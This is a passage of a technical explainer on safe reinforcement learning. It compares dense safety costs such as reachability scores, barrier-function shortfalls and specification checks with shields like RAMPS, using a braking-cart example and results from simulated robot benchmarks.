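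In the ordinary Lagrangian, λ is a dual variable because it multiplies the same excess, J_c − b, that is used to update it. In RADPO, λ multiplies predicted reachability but is updated from measured cost. The policy and λ updates therefore no longer come from one Lagrangian, so the proof that there is no duality gap does not apply. λ works more like a thermostat, which turns up the heating when the room is cold. If λ settles strictly between 0 and 10, the measured cost must equal the budget, but another policy with the same cost might get more reward.

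Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, had already used separate signals for the policy and λ. They train the policy on a discounted "guiding" penalty but update λ using the original constraint, such as a limit on average motor torque. They prove that training ends in a policy that meets the constraint if every local minimum of the guiding penalty also meets it. On six simulated robots with a torque limit of 25 per cent, their method finished with average torque between 15.2 and 26.7 per cent, slightly over the limit on three of the robots.

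A similar condition is plausible for RADPO, since a policy with zero reachability also has zero future cost, but Simsir and colleagues do not prove convergence to a policy within the budget. Thananjeyan and colleagues tested a baseline that also subtracted λ times a first-hit score from the reward. That baseline adjusted λ using predicted risk, so a critic that underestimated the risk could lower λ while the agent kept failing. RADPO avoids this error because it adjusts λ using measured costs.

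Simsir and colleagues do prove a bound on the measured costs. Each excess over the budget raises λ, and λ cannot climb past its cap, λ_max. If the update never has to cut λ off at the cap, the average of C over N updates is at most

b + b(λ_max − λ_0)/(αN),

where λ_0 is the starting value. The bound is often loose at the lengths of training they used. On the two tasks called Circle, b = 25, α = 0.005 and λ starts at 0. Three million steps in episodes of 1,000 steps allow at most 3,000 updates, and with that many the bound is 41.7. On CarGoal1, where α = 0.055, it is 26.5. On HalfCheetah, with at most 1,000 updates and α = 0.01, it is at least 50, twice the budget.

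An average can also hide episodes with very high costs. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) measured the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes. It reported that none of the several changes it tested to standard methods, including a λ updated from the ten most recent episodes, brought this figure into the range the paper defines as safe. RADPO's controller uses only average costs, so it doesn't protect against such episodes either.

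### How the accumulated penalty relates to cost

The penalties add up over an episode, which raises the question of how their total compares with the cost that the budget limits. Leave out βλ and define two discounted totals for what happens after the present step:

G = E[F(s_1) + γF(s_2) + γ²F(s_3) + …]

D = E[e_1 + γe_2 + γ²e_3 + …]

G is the accumulated reachability and D the discounted number of future cost events. If γ_c is smaller than γ, then

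D ≤ G ≤ D / (1 − γ_c/γ).

The lower bound follows from the recursion. F(s) is the probability of a cost event on the step taken from s plus a nonnegative term, so each term of G is at least as large as the matching term of D. If no single cost exceeds c_max, the expected discounted cost after the present step is therefore at most c_max γG, which means that a policy with a high future cost must also have a high accumulated penalty.

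For the upper bound, consider a cost event u steps ahead. It can raise the score of each of the u states the agent visits before it happens. Together these contributions have a weight of at most

γ^(u−1) (1 + γ_c/γ + (γ_c/γ)² + … + (γ_c/γ)^(u−1)),

while D counts the same event with a weight of γ^(u−1). The series in brackets is always less than 1/(1 − γ_c/γ). With the values that RADPO uses, γ = 0.99 and γ_c = 0.9, that limit is 11.

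The penalty may therefore overstate future exposure to cost by up to a factor of eleven, depending on how the costs are spread out. For the coasting cart, G is 1.89 and D is 0.99, a ratio of 1.9. A single certain violation 20 steps ahead has a ratio of 9.4. If the agent violates the constraint on every step, F is 1 throughout and the ratio is 1.

The penalty favours long violations over short ones. For example, two policies can both have an episode cost of 25 over 1,000 steps. One enters a hazard once, late in the episode, and stays for 25 steps. The other enters for a single step every 40 steps. Ignoring the reward's discount, the accumulated reachability is about 34 for the first and about 246 for the second, because reachability is also positive in the steps before each entry. λ is the same for both, so the agent would need much more reward to prefer the second. That may suit a designer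 who mainly wants to prevent entries, but this preference isn't part of a budget on the number of unsafe steps.

The bounds also assume an exact score for a fixed policy. They show that the penalty is a reasonable stand-in for cost, but they don't guarantee that a trained agent will stay within its budget.

### Results on ten tasks

Simsir and colleagues tested RADPO on ten tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated safety problems. In the Goal tasks, a simple robot or a car must reach a series of targets without entering hazard regions. In the Circle tasks, it must drive around a circle without crossing either of two boundary lines. In the other six tasks, a walking, running or swimming robot must stay below a speed limit. Each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost, and the cost limit is 25 per episode.

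The baselines were PPO-Lagrangian, SAC-Lagrangian (the same idea applied to an algorithm that reuses stored experience), CAL, ALGD and RESPO, which kept its own limit of zero. Each configuration had six training runs. Late in training, the average results were as follows:

| Tasks | RADPO compared with the baselines |
|---|---|
| PointCircle1, CarCircle1 | Higher return and lower cost than all of them |
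| PointGoal1, CarGoal1 | Highest return |
| HalfCheetah, Humanoid, Swimmer, Walker2d | No baseline had both a higher return and a lower cost |
| Ant, Hopper | Baselines reached better combinations of return and cost |

The Circle results are the strongest. The standard in the third row is weaker, because a method can meet it by having the lowest cost even if it earns very little reward. All these figures come from training episodes, in which the agent still explores, so costs could be noticeably different in evaluation episodes without exploration noise.

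Tuning may account for part of RADPO's lead. Simsir and colleagues chose five of its settings separately for each task. The penalty coefficient β ranges from 0.025 on Swimmer to 2.4 on Humanoid, and the step size α from 0.002 on Hopper to 0.12 on Humanoid. PPO-Lagrangian was not tuned for individual tasks, and SAC-Lagrangian had only two configurations for all ten tasks, but CAL and RESPO did have task-specific settings. A designer with a new task would still have to find suitable values, and each trial would produce more failures.

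### Testing the signal and its placement

Three further experiments changed how the penalty works, on CarGoal1, PointCircle1 and HalfCheetah. One variant replaced reachability with the prediction of an ordinary discounted cost critic. Another subtracted only the cost recorded on each step, which makes the penalty sparse again. These signals have different typical sizes, so Simsir and colleagues adjusted β with the aim of keeping the average penalty the same:

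| Task | β with reachability | β with discounted cost critic | β with recorded cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| PointCircle1 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.5 | 0.254 | 2.467 |

On CarGoal1, RADPO's cost settled close to the budget. The variant with recorded costs had a higher return, but its cost stayed over budget, and the discounted critic did worse on both return and cost. On PointCircle1, all three had similar returns, but RADPO had the fewest violations late in training. On HalfCheetah, RADPO had the lowest cost but gave up some return.

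Comparing the reachability score with recorded costs is the most direct test of whether an early warning helps, and on the two navigation tasks the warning did better. But the matching of β looks doubtful there. An accurate reachability score must on average be at least as large as the recorded cost, and larger if the agent can predict violations. The recorded cost should therefore have a larger β, as it did on HalfCheetah, but on both navigation tasks the two costs had the same β. The sparse variant probably trained with a weaker average penalty, which could explain some of its extra violations, although λ could rise to compensate until it reached its cap.

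Density alone cannot explain the discounted critic's poor result on CarGoal1, because the reachability critic is equally dense. The range of predictions may matter, since a first-hit score cannot exceed 1, while an ordinary cost critic has no such limit and can accumulate errors through its own predictions. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022) kept the first-hit recursion for this reason, even in driving tasks where the episode continues after a violation.

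The last variant left the reward unshaped and subtracted λ times a cost estimate from the scores that weight the candidate actions. On CarGoal1, returns fell sharply before partly recovering, and on PointCircle1 they never recovered. On HalfCheetah, this variant kept a higher return, with a cost near the budget. It also used the discounted critic, so it differs from RADPO in two respects. It is better compared with the variant that put the same critic's predictions into the reward.

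A likely cause of the instability is that a change in λ then immediately alters the policy's training weights, whereas reward shaping passes the change through the reward critic, which adapts gradually. That delay may have smoothed the updates here, though it is usually a drawback of training one critic on the combined signal. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (Cheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which presents ALGD, describes a related problem. When the Lagrangian guides a diffusion policy directly, errors in the cost critic and swings in λ distort the distribution of actions the policy learns. ALGD adds a quadratic penalty to smooth the objective near the constraint boundary.

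A larger γ_c, which extends RADPO's warning further back in time, made the policy more conservative, especially on HalfCheetah. A larger β also made it more conservative, and on PointGoal1 a very large β outweighed the reward, so the policy failed to learn the task.

### A critic trained on old failures

The theory concerns the current policy, but the critic also trains on stored experience from earlier ones. Suppose half the stored steps from (8, 4) come from an old policy that coasted into the wall, and the other half come from the current policy, which brakes in time. The critic learns a score of 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.45 for that state, although the true score for the current policy is 0. The agent then receives a penalty for reaching a state it handles safely.

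Simsir and colleagues accept this mismatch because stored failures remain available after the policy has become safer and new failures are rare. The store holds a million steps, which is the full length of training on five of the six speed-limit tasks, so at the end the critic is still learning from the agent's initial random actions. Srinivasan and colleagues warned that training on all past data can make such a critic "too pessimistic". They trained theirs on new episodes from a policy that was already avoiding actions the critic rated as risky. The critic of Thananjeyan and colleagues takes the action as an input and predicts what the current policy would do next, which also reduces the mismatch. RADPO's critic receives only the state, so it cannot reduce the mismatch this way.

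The score also discards severity. A light touch and a high-speed crash each count as one event, although λ still depends on the full recorded cost. This made no difference in the ten tasks, where every cost was 0 or 1.

A low score also does not guarantee that a state is safe, because failure may only be unlikely or far off. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) compared Srinivasan and colleagues' critic with the true safety value on a double integrator (a point whose acceleration the agent controls, much like the cart). The critic identified most of the safe states, but its accuracy depended heavily on the threshold used to separate safe states from unsafe ones. RADPO avoids choosing a threshold by using the score only as a penalty.

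Simsir and colleagues expect the method to help most when an agent can foresee and avoid a violation, such as hitting an obstacle. When unsafe behaviour lasts for many steps, such as running above a speed limit, the ordinary cost already provides a strong signal. The benefit was larger on CarGoal1 than on HalfCheetah, which fits this explanation, but two tasks are not enough to confirm it.

A more basic problem is that this critic, like an ordinary cost critic, learns about danger only from failures. The ten tasks do not test how well it learns when failures are rare, because an agent exactly at the budget incurs a cost on 25 of every 1,000 steps, which gives the critic plenty of examples.

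Thananjeyan and colleagues dealt with the shortage by recording violations in advance, for instance by steering a simulated robot towards the nearest obstacle. On a task where a robot arm had to pull out one block without toppling others, they normally used 20,000 recorded steps, though 1,000 were enough for good performance. Without pretraining on such recordings, their method did much worse. The recordings are easy to make in simulation, but on a real machine somebody has to cause the failures under controlled conditions.

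## Barrier functions: a cost for approaching danger too fast

A designer who knows how a system moves can provide a warning before the first failure. Control engineers often put this knowledge into a barrier function, which limits how fast a system may approach danger and lowers that limit as the system gets closer. They mostly use it in a shield, a filter that replaces unsafe actions before the agent executes them, but the same calculation can produce a cost.

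### The barrier condition and its shortfall

A barrier function h is a function of the state that is positive inside a safe set. The agent must choose its action so that the next state s' satisfies

h(s') ≥ κ h(s).

The barrier decay κ, a number between 0 and 1, is the minimum fraction of h that must remain after one step. If κ is above zero and h starts positive, h stays positive, because at least κ^n of its initial value remains after n steps. The function h is a valid barrier only if every state in the safe set has at least one action that meets this condition.

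For the cart, take the spare braking distance, h = x − v(v − 1)/2, which is also its Hamilton-Jacobi value. Full braking leaves h unchanged, so an acceptable action always exists. The amount by which an action misses the condition can serve as a cost:

max(0, κ h(s) − h(s'))

At (12, 4), h is 6. With κ = 0.5, at least 3 must remain after the next step:

| Action | Next state | h there | Shortfall cost | Indicator cost |
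|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | (9, 3) | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Coast | (8, 4) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Speed up | (7, 5) | −3 | 6 | 0 |

Coasting lowers h by v, and speeding up lowers it by 2v + 1, so neither incurs a cost when the wall is far enough away. With κ = 0.5, a cart at speed 4 can coast at no cost if it is at least 14 metres from the wall, and speed up at no cost if it is at least 24 metres away. With κ = 0.9, those distances grow to 46 and 96 metres. The designer therefore uses κ to set how far from the wall the cost starts.

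The cost depends on the speed of approach, not on closeness. A cart parked four metres from the wall incurs no cost because its h does not change. Coasting once from (12, 4) incurs the same cost as a crash, so counting the shortfall towards the budget makes the limit stricter, as any added nonnegative cost would.

### Why one step can be too short

The raw distance to the wall, h = x, is a simpler barrier than the braking formula, but it can miss an unavoidable crash. At (6, 4), full braking leads to (3, 3), which just satisfies the condition because 3 is half of 6, even though a crash is already certain. A two-step test detects the problem, because it requires at least 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 metres to remain after two steps and full braking leaves only 1.

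By then it is too late to help, so the test has to look further ahead from an earlier state. At (10, 4) the cart can still stop. Suppose it takes one action and then brakes fully:

| First action | Distance after 1 step (at least 5) | After 2 steps (at least 2.5) | After 3 steps (at least 1.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Coast | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Speed up | 5 | 1 | −2 |

The one-step test accepts all three actions. The two-step test rejects speeding up, but only the three-step test rejects coasting, which leads to (6, 4).

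In some systems, a one-step test gives the same result for every action. *Robust Adaptive Multi-Step Predictive Shielding* (Ambadkar, Chudiwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a pendulum whose angle must stay below a limit. The motor's torque changes the speed of rotation in the first step and the angle only in the second, so a one-step test on the angle cannot distinguish between torques. Such a constraint has a relative degree of two.

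One remedy is to include speed in the barrier, as the braking formula does. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) does this for a simulated quadrotor with a minimum altitude. Its barrier is a weighted sum of the height above the minimum and the vertical speed, which makes the one-step test about 40 times more sensitive to thrust. However, the designer has to find such a combination for each new system. The other remedy is to keep the simple barrier and test several steps ahead, as Ambadkar and colleagues did.

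### A shield with a learned linear model

Shields that offer formal guarantees need a model of the system. Many earlier shields divided the state space into regions and fitted a separate linear model in each, which becomes impractical above about ten state variables. Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig (2022), in *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions*, proposed a shield called SPICE that computes a weakest precondition, the least restrictive condition on the current action that makes the following states safe according to the model.

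*Safer Policies via Affine Representations using Koopman Dynamics*, by Ambadkar, Chudiwal and colleagues, presents SPARKD, a shield from Ambadkar's group at Pennsylvania State University that combines this calculation with a different kind of model. Following an idea from Koopman operator theory, SPARKD describes the state with a longer list of features, chosen so that they change nearly linearly at each step even if the original motion is not linear. One linear model then covers the whole space. Ambadkar told AIhub that this approach extended shielding to 17 dimensions.

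The group's next shield, RAMPS, replaces the weakest precondition with a barrier condition over several steps. It can use Koopman features or a simple linear regression on the original state. If z is the vector of state variables or features and u the action, the model is

z' = A z + B u + c + w,

where training determines A, B and c, and w is the model's error, with each component assumed to be no larger than ε. For each linear safety limit, the shield looks for a sequence of actions that satisfies

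h(z_j) ≥ κ^j h(z) + E_j

for every step j up to a horizon H, starting with the first step that the present action can influence. Here z_j is the predicted state after j steps. The tightening term E_j is a safety margin for accumulated model error:

E_j = ε (‖p‖ + ‖pA‖ + … + ‖pA^(j−1)‖)

The row vector p contains the coefficients of the safety limit, and ‖·‖ is the sum of absolute values.

The cart shows where this sum comes from. With h = x, an error of ε in the last predicted distance contributes ε. An error one step earlier affects both distance and speed, and the speed error shifts the distance again on the next step, so it contributes up to 2ε. An error two steps earlier contributes up to 3ε. The three-step test therefore needs a margin of (1 + 2 + 3)ε = 6ε, and a five-step test needs 15ε.

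With ε = 0.5 at (10, 4), the three-step requirement rises from 1.25 to 4.25 metres. The shield then rejects every three-step plan, even full braking, although that would leave the cart 4 metres to spare. Over two steps the requirement is 4 metres, so braking first is acceptable because it leaves 5 metres, but coasting first leaves only 3. A longer look-ahead catches more traps, but with an inaccurate model it also rejects more safe plans.

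To handle this trade-off, RAMPS searches for the longest horizon, up to five steps, that still allows an acceptable plan. It then solves a quadratic program, a minimisation problem with a squared objective and linear constraints, to find the plan whose first action is closest to the one the agent proposed. The agent executes only that first action, and the shield plans again at the next step. If no horizon works, a backup policy takes over. Ambadkar and colleagues report that the calculation took an average of 0.23 to 0.40 milliseconds per step in their tests.

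### Violations and rewards with RAMPS

Ambadkar and colleagues tested RAMPS on a pendulum and four simulated walking or running robots. The largest, a humanoid, has 348 state variables and 17 action variables. They trained the agents behind the shield with PPO and with SAC, and compared them with three methods for constrained problems (Sauté RL, CUP and P3O) and with SPICE. The three constrained methods received a cost of 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. All baselines also lost 100 points of reward at a violation, and the episode ended there. These are the total violations during training:

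| Method | Pendulum | Hopper | Cheetah | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sauté RL | 91 ± 22 | 703 ± 78 | 183 ± 25 | 1,221 ± 203 | 319 ± 106 |
| CUP | 184 ± 225 | 673 ± 63 | 122 ± 22 | 1,883 ± 221 | 172 ± 90 |
| P3O | 173 ± 166 | 620 ± 6 | 185 ± 8 | 1,481 ± 446 | 183 ± 45 |
| SPICE with Koopman features | 87 ± 8 | 459 ± 105 | 169 ± 70 | Failed | Failed |
| RAMPS, linear regression, PPO | 69 ± 6 | 193 ± 44 | 7 ± 7 | 162 ± 42 | 137 ± 134 |
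| RAMPS, Koopman features, PPO | 53 ± 6 | 172 ± 15 | 26 ± 17 | 111 ± 23 | 154 ± 25 |
| RAMPS, Koopman features, SAC | 25 ± 26 | 49 ± 10 | 21 ± 4 | 242 ± 38 | 11 ± 7 |

On each of the four robots, the best version of RAMPS had over 90 per cent fewer violations than the best constrained method. This comparison favours RAMPS because it picks the best of three versions for each robot. On the humanoid, the two PPO versions were not clearly better than CUP. Ambadkar and colleagues attribute this to PPO, which can become unstable when the executed action differs from the one the policy chose.

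RAMPS earned rewards that were competitive with those of the baselines and often higher. On the cheetah, the version with linear regression had the fewest violations but earned less than the version with Koopman features, because its larger error bound made the shield change the agent's actions more. In a harder humanoid test with limits on 21 speeds, RAMPS had 256 violations and reached a reward of 5,000, while the constrained methods had more than 3,000 violations and their rewards stayed near 500.

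Ambadkar and colleagues also ran the constrained methods with only the binary cost, without the 100-point penalty at termination. None learned a safe or well-performing policy within the training budget. This supports the view that a sparse binary cost is hard to learn from, but it doesn't isolate the effect of sparsity. The penalty came at the same moment as the cost, so it made the signal stronger but not earlier, and that was enough for the methods to learn something. The published comparison also omits plain PPO-Lagrangian.

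### How far the guarantee reaches

RAMPS is proven to keep the system in the safe set, provided that an acceptable plan exists at every step and the model's error never exceeds ε. The first condition held on more than 98 per cent of steps. It held on every step for the pendulum and the humanoid, where the shield never needed its backup policy, yet both tasks had violations. The model's error must therefore have exceeded ε, unless the violations happened while the agent was still collecting its first data and the shield had no model.

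Ambadkar and colleagues set ε at the 99th percentile of the errors they measured on held-out data, so some errors above ε should be expected. They prove that the system stays safe for K steps with probability at least 1 − Kδ, where δ is the probability that a single error exceeds ε. With the 99th percentile, their formula always gives a δ above 0.01, so the bound guarantees nothing beyond 100 steps, and a locomotion episode can last 1,000. The true risk is probably far lower, because a large error causes a violation only when the system is already near a limit. Still, the low violation counts are an experimental result that the proof does not guarantee.

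When Ambadkar and colleagues removed the margin for model error, E_j, from the conditions, violations continued throughout training regardless of the other settings. Too large a κ often left the shield without an acceptable plan, and both safety and reward got worse.

### From a shield to a dense cost

The RAMPS shield computes how close each plan comes to breaking a condition, but the agent only sees which action the shield executed. In *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, a summary of his doctoral work, Ambadkar (2026) describes the next step as using the analysis from SPARKD and RAMPS to generate continuous costs automatically, in place of binary penalties. In his AIhub interview, he says these costs are intended for Lagrangian agents. Neither text gives an algorithm or a result for this.

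The group does not appear to have published one since. ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers, lists two 2026 papers by Ambadkar and his adviser Abhinav Verma: RAMPS and a paper on refining task specifications. The index is incomplete, since it omits SPARKD.

The following three costs are therefore examples of what such a method could use, not the group's proposals. They all apply to the cart at (10, 4), with h = x, κ = 0.5, a three-step horizon and a perfect model. The cart can brake or accelerate by any amount up to 1.

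| Proposed action | Constraint slack | Shield's correction | Lost horizon | Indicator cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coast | 0.25 | 0.08 | 1 | 0 |
| Speed up | 3.25 | 1.08 | 2 | 0 |

- Constraint slack is the largest amount by which the best plan after the proposed action misses a condition. Coasting leaves 1 metre after three steps where the condition requires 1.25.
- The shield's correction is the distance between the proposed action and the nearest acceptable one, which here is braking with a strength of 0.08.
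- Lost horizon is the number of steps by which the proposed action shortens the longest acceptable plan. After coasting, the conditions hold for two steps instead of three.

All three rank the actions correctly but measure different things. Slack is in metres, so a designer with limits on both distance and speed would have to decide how many metres equal one unit of speed. The correction avoids this because it is always in units of action, but it can be misleadingly small. Coasting from (10, 4) makes a crash certain, yet its cost is only 0.08 because very light braking would have been enough. Lost horizon needs no units, but it changes in whole steps, and a poor model can shorten the horizon even when there is no danger.

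If the shield stays on during training, the cart never coasts, so the cost applies to a proposed action that the cart never took. A cost critic trained on recorded steps would have to keep the proposed action separate from the executed one.

### A shortfall penalty in practice

Kushwaha and Biron's quadrotor study includes the closest test of the first idea. They fitted a linear model on Koopman-style features and used it in a one-step shield for SAC. They then added a second use of the same barrier. When the policy proposes an action, its training loss grows by the square of the predicted shortfall:

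max(0, κ h(z) + ρ − h(ẑ'))²

Here ẑ' is the predicted next state and ρ is a margin for model error, set at the 95th percentile of the errors measured in the direction of the barrier. The reward critic learns from the action the shield executed, while the penalty applies to the action the policy proposed. The penalty has a fixed weight of 1 and no Lagrange multiplier. It was always used together with the shield, so its own contribution is unknown.

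Their violation rate is the share of steps with a negative h, averaged over three training runs:

| Task | Margin ρ | Shield and penalty | SAC-Lagrangian | Unconstrained SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole tracking | 0.0009 | 0.0% | 33.2% | 35.0% |
| Quadrotor tracking | 0.0013 | 0.4% | 1.5% | 12.5% |
| Walker | 0.698 | 37.0% | 3.3% | 77.8% |
| HalfCheetah | 1.782 | 82.8% | 97.7% | 97.9% |

On CartPole, where a cart balances a pole and must stay within 0.2 metres of the centre, the shield changed only about 0.02 per cent of the actions by the end of training, so the policy had evidently learned to propose acceptable actions by itself. The zero violation rate is harder to interpret, because the barrier may have used a looser limit than the one Kushwaha and Biron describe. They report a smallest barrier value of about 1.8 on this task, which is impossible for a cart that stays within 0.2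 metres if the barrier is its distance from the limit. On the related task of keeping the cart still, the shielded agent and unconstrained SAC had the same average cost, 9.6, even though their violation rates were 0 and 23 per cent respectively.

On the quadrotor, a plain penalty of 1 for each violation did almost as well as the shield, with violations on 0.7 per cent of steps and a higher return. On Walker, the ordinary Lagrangian method was far safer than the shield and received slightly more reward. The two running robots hit the ground with every stride, which changes their speed abruptly, and the linear model predicted these changes badly.

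On HalfCheetah, where the model was poor, the shielded agent broke its speed limit on most steps and still earned about 70 per cent less than unconstrained SAC. Kushwaha and Biron blame the barrier penalty, which kept discouraging high speeds although the shield's corrections were negligible. They argue that the shield was inactive because any action satisfies the condition once h is far below zero. That seems doubtful, because with their κ of 0.1 the condition would require the robot to remove about nine tenths of its excess speed in a single step. More likely, no action could meet the condition. Their shield relaxes the condition in such cases, which fits the high rate of relaxed conditions they report on both robots.

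### What a wrong model does to the warning

A shield has to predict the next state before the agent acts, but the one-step shortfall cost can be computed after the step from the recorded states. It is therefore unaffected by prediction errors, though errors in h still affect it.

Suppose the floor is wet and full braking lowers the cart's speed by only 0.5 per step, while the designer still uses the dry-floor formula for h. From (12, 4) the cart now needs 14 metres to stop, so a crash is certain. With κ = 0.5, full braking produces these costs:

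| Step | State | h by the dry-floor formula | Required | Shortfall cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (8.5, 3.5) | 4.125 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | (5.5, 3) | 2.5 | 2.063 | 0 |
| 3 | (3, 2.5) | 1.125 | 1.25 | 0.125 |
| 4 | (1, 2) | 0 | 0.563 | 0.563 |

The cart hits the wall on the fifth step, but the cost becomes positive only on the third. A larger κ makes the cost start earlier, because h falls from the first step here, whereas full braking on a dry floor would keep it constant. With κ = 0.9, the cost is already 1.275 on the first step. However, the agent then also incurs a cost for coasting at distances where it would have enough room to stop even on the wet floor.

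Adding a margin for model error makes a shield safer, but it can make a cost penalize safe behaviour. For example, with κ = 0.5 and a margin of 1, the condition requires a cart parked one metre from the wall to have an h of at least 1.5. Its h is 1, so it incurs a cost of 0.5 on every step for standing still, or 50 over 100 steps. In a shield, the same margin would only trigger the backup policy, which could keep the cart parked.

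The margin also depends on where the errors were measured. Kushwaha and Biron used data from random actions and warn that a trained policy visits other states, where the errors may be larger. RAMPS partly avoids this problem by refitting its model and error bound on new data during training.

### A barrier on the budget

Some papers use the word "barrier" for something quite different. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, apply one to the budget. Their method, PCPO, looks at the gap g = J_c − b between the policy's expected cost and its limit, and subtracts this penalty from the objective:

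φ(g) = −(1/τ) log(−g) if g ≤ −1/τ²

Above that threshold, the penalty continues as a straight line with slope τ, so it stays finite when the policy exceeds its budget. τ controls how sharply the penalty rises. The slope of φ sets the weight on cost, as a Lagrange multiplier would. It is 1/(τ|g|) on the curved part and τ on the straight part. With τ = 10 and a budget of 25, the weight is 0.02 at an expected cost of 20, 0.1 at 24 and 1 at 24.9. It reaches its maximum of 10 just below the budget.

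PCPO therefore reacts before the policy exceeds its budget, which addresses the delay in the ordinary multiplier. However, its weight is the same whether the cart is at (6, 4) or a hundred metres from the wall, and the cost critic still learns only from the original costs. With a strict budget, PCPO also loses its early reaction. Expected cost cannot be negative, so with a budget of 0.005 the gap never falls below −0.005. With τ = 10, the gap is then always on the straight part, and the weight is a constant 10.

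PCPO also adds an exploration bonus near the limit for actions that strongly affect the expected cost. The formula uses the effect's absolute size, so an action that raises the cost can get the same bonus as one that lowers it. The penalty and the bonus change the problem slightly. For a single constraint, the gap from the original optimum is provably at most 1/τ plus a term for the bonus.

On four simulated robots with speed limits, PCPO was the only one of seven methods to combine an average cost within the limit with the highest return among the methods within it, and it did so on every robot. The averages cover six training runs:

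| Robot | Cost limit | PCPO return | PCPO cost | TRPO-Lagrangian return | TRPO-Lagrangian cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 250 | 1,342 | 239 | 1,307 | 259 |
| Walker | 333 | 3,572 | 313 | 2,785 | 295 |
| Ant | 465 | 3,752 | 449 | 3,444 | 467 |
| HalfCheetah | 450 | 3,747 | 432 | 3,303 | 515 |

IPO, an earlier method with a logarithmic barrier on the budget, exceeded the limit on three of the four tasks, so the barrier alone doesn't explain the result. These tasks also produce hundreds of costs per episode, so they provide little evidence about sparse costs.

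### Shields and costs compared

*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) describes several uses of barrier functions in reinforcement learning, including shaping a reward or cost and filtering actions. Filtering gives the stronger guarantee because, while its assumptions hold, a filter prevents violations from the first step on which it is active, whereas an agent with a dense cost still has to learn from that cost. In their quadrotor paper, Kushwaha and Biron object that penalties guarantee nothing about individual steps and that their effect depends heavily on the chosen weight.

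Lagrangian training partly addresses the second objection, because λ adjusts the overall weight on cost in response to measured violations. The designer still has to choose κ and decide how much a shortfall should count relative to a crash, and λ doesn't correct either choice. The first objection still applies, because the budget limits only an average.

However, *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) points out that shields which plan a route back to a known safe region need a description of the safe states. With random disturbances, no such shield can guarantee safety forever, because, as *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) explains, each step carries some chance of a disturbance large enough to push the system out of the safe set. Kushwaha and Biron's review names two further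 open problems for barrier shields. The shield may find no acceptable action, or it may cause a deadlock, in which the agent stays safe but makes no progress.

Shields and costs also fail differently. A shield allows a fatal action if its model is too optimistic, and blocks a good action every time if its model is too cautious. When a cost is too high in some states, a large enough reward can still outweigh it, and the crash limit still applies if λ is updated from the true violations. The Walker results fit this pattern, since the Lagrangian method, which needed no model, did better than the shield with a poor model.

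A cost also has a practical advantage, because the agent needs it only during training. A shield has to run on the finished robot, where it needs a model and a measurement of every constrained variable. Ambadkar told AIhub that RAMPS cannot handle agents that receive only camera images, since nobody can write a safety limit in terms of pixels. A simulator has the true positions and speeds behind the images, so a designer could use those to compute the barrier during training and give the agent only the resulting cost.

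## Costs computed by checking a policy against a written specification

A barrier function requires a formula for the remaining safety margin. A designer who cannot write one may still be able to state a rule, such as never driving forward when an obstacle is close ahead. Software can then check how often the agent's current policy would break the rule, including in situations the agent has never encountered, and training can use the result as a penalty.

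### A rule as a region and a forbidden action

In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (2023), Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues developed this idea for small wheeled robots. A journal version followed in *ACM Transactions on Intelligent Systems and Technology* in February 2026. Each of their safety properties specifies an interval for every number the policy receives and an action the policy must not choose when all its inputs fall within those intervals.

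The robot receives 11 laser distance readings, scaled to between 0 and 1, and the distance and direction of its target. The rule about obstacles in front forbids driving forward when the middle reading is at most 0.05, whatever the other inputs are. In measurements, the robot needed a distance of 0.05 to turn away at full speed, so the rule already partly accounts for how the robot moves.

The violation metric is the share of the region in which the policy would choose the forbidden action. For the cart, a rule could forbid coasting at a speed between 4 and 5 within ten metres of the wall, because a cart that coasts there can no longer stop. If the current policy coasts when the wall is more than seven metres away and brakes otherwise, it chooses the forbidden action in three of the ten metres, so its violation is 0.3.

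### Estimating the share by sampling

At each step, the algorithm

1. finds the properties whose regions contain the current state,
2. draws a fixed number of random points from each of those regions,
3. runs the policy network on every point and counts those where the forbidden action gets the highest score, and
4. divides the count by the total number of points and subtracts the result from the reward.

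When the cart reaches (8, 4), the algorithm might draw 100 combinations of distance and speed, find that the policy would coast at 30 of them, and subtract 0.3, even though the cart has not crashed. The check takes no extra steps in the environment because the 100 combinations are only inputs to the network.

The penalty depends on how the policy behaves across the region, not on the action the agent has just taken. If the cart coasts from (8, 4) to (4, 4), where this policy brakes, it is still in the region and receives another penalty of 0.3. If it brakes at (8, 4), it reaches (5, 3), which is outside the region, and receives no further penalty. The agent can learn that braking is better, but only because braking takes it out of the region sooner.

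Formal verification tools can compute the share without sampling, but they are slow. Even deciding whether a neural network breaks such a rule anywhere in a region is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the network. Marchesini and colleagues compared their estimate with ProVe, a verification tool, on ten policies from different points in training and three rules:

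| Method | Average violation | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| ProVe | 76.53% | 2 min 37 s |
| 100 samples | 76.00% | 0.053 s |
| 1,000 samples | 76.13% | 0.056 s |
| 10,000 samples | 76.17% | 0.060 s |

A million exact checks would take about five years, while a million checks with 100 samples each would take about 15 hours. The sampled estimates were within 0.7 per cent of the exact value. With 10,000 samples, the gap is larger than random sampling should produce, so the two methods probably also differ in some other detail, but the gap is too small to matter for a penalty.

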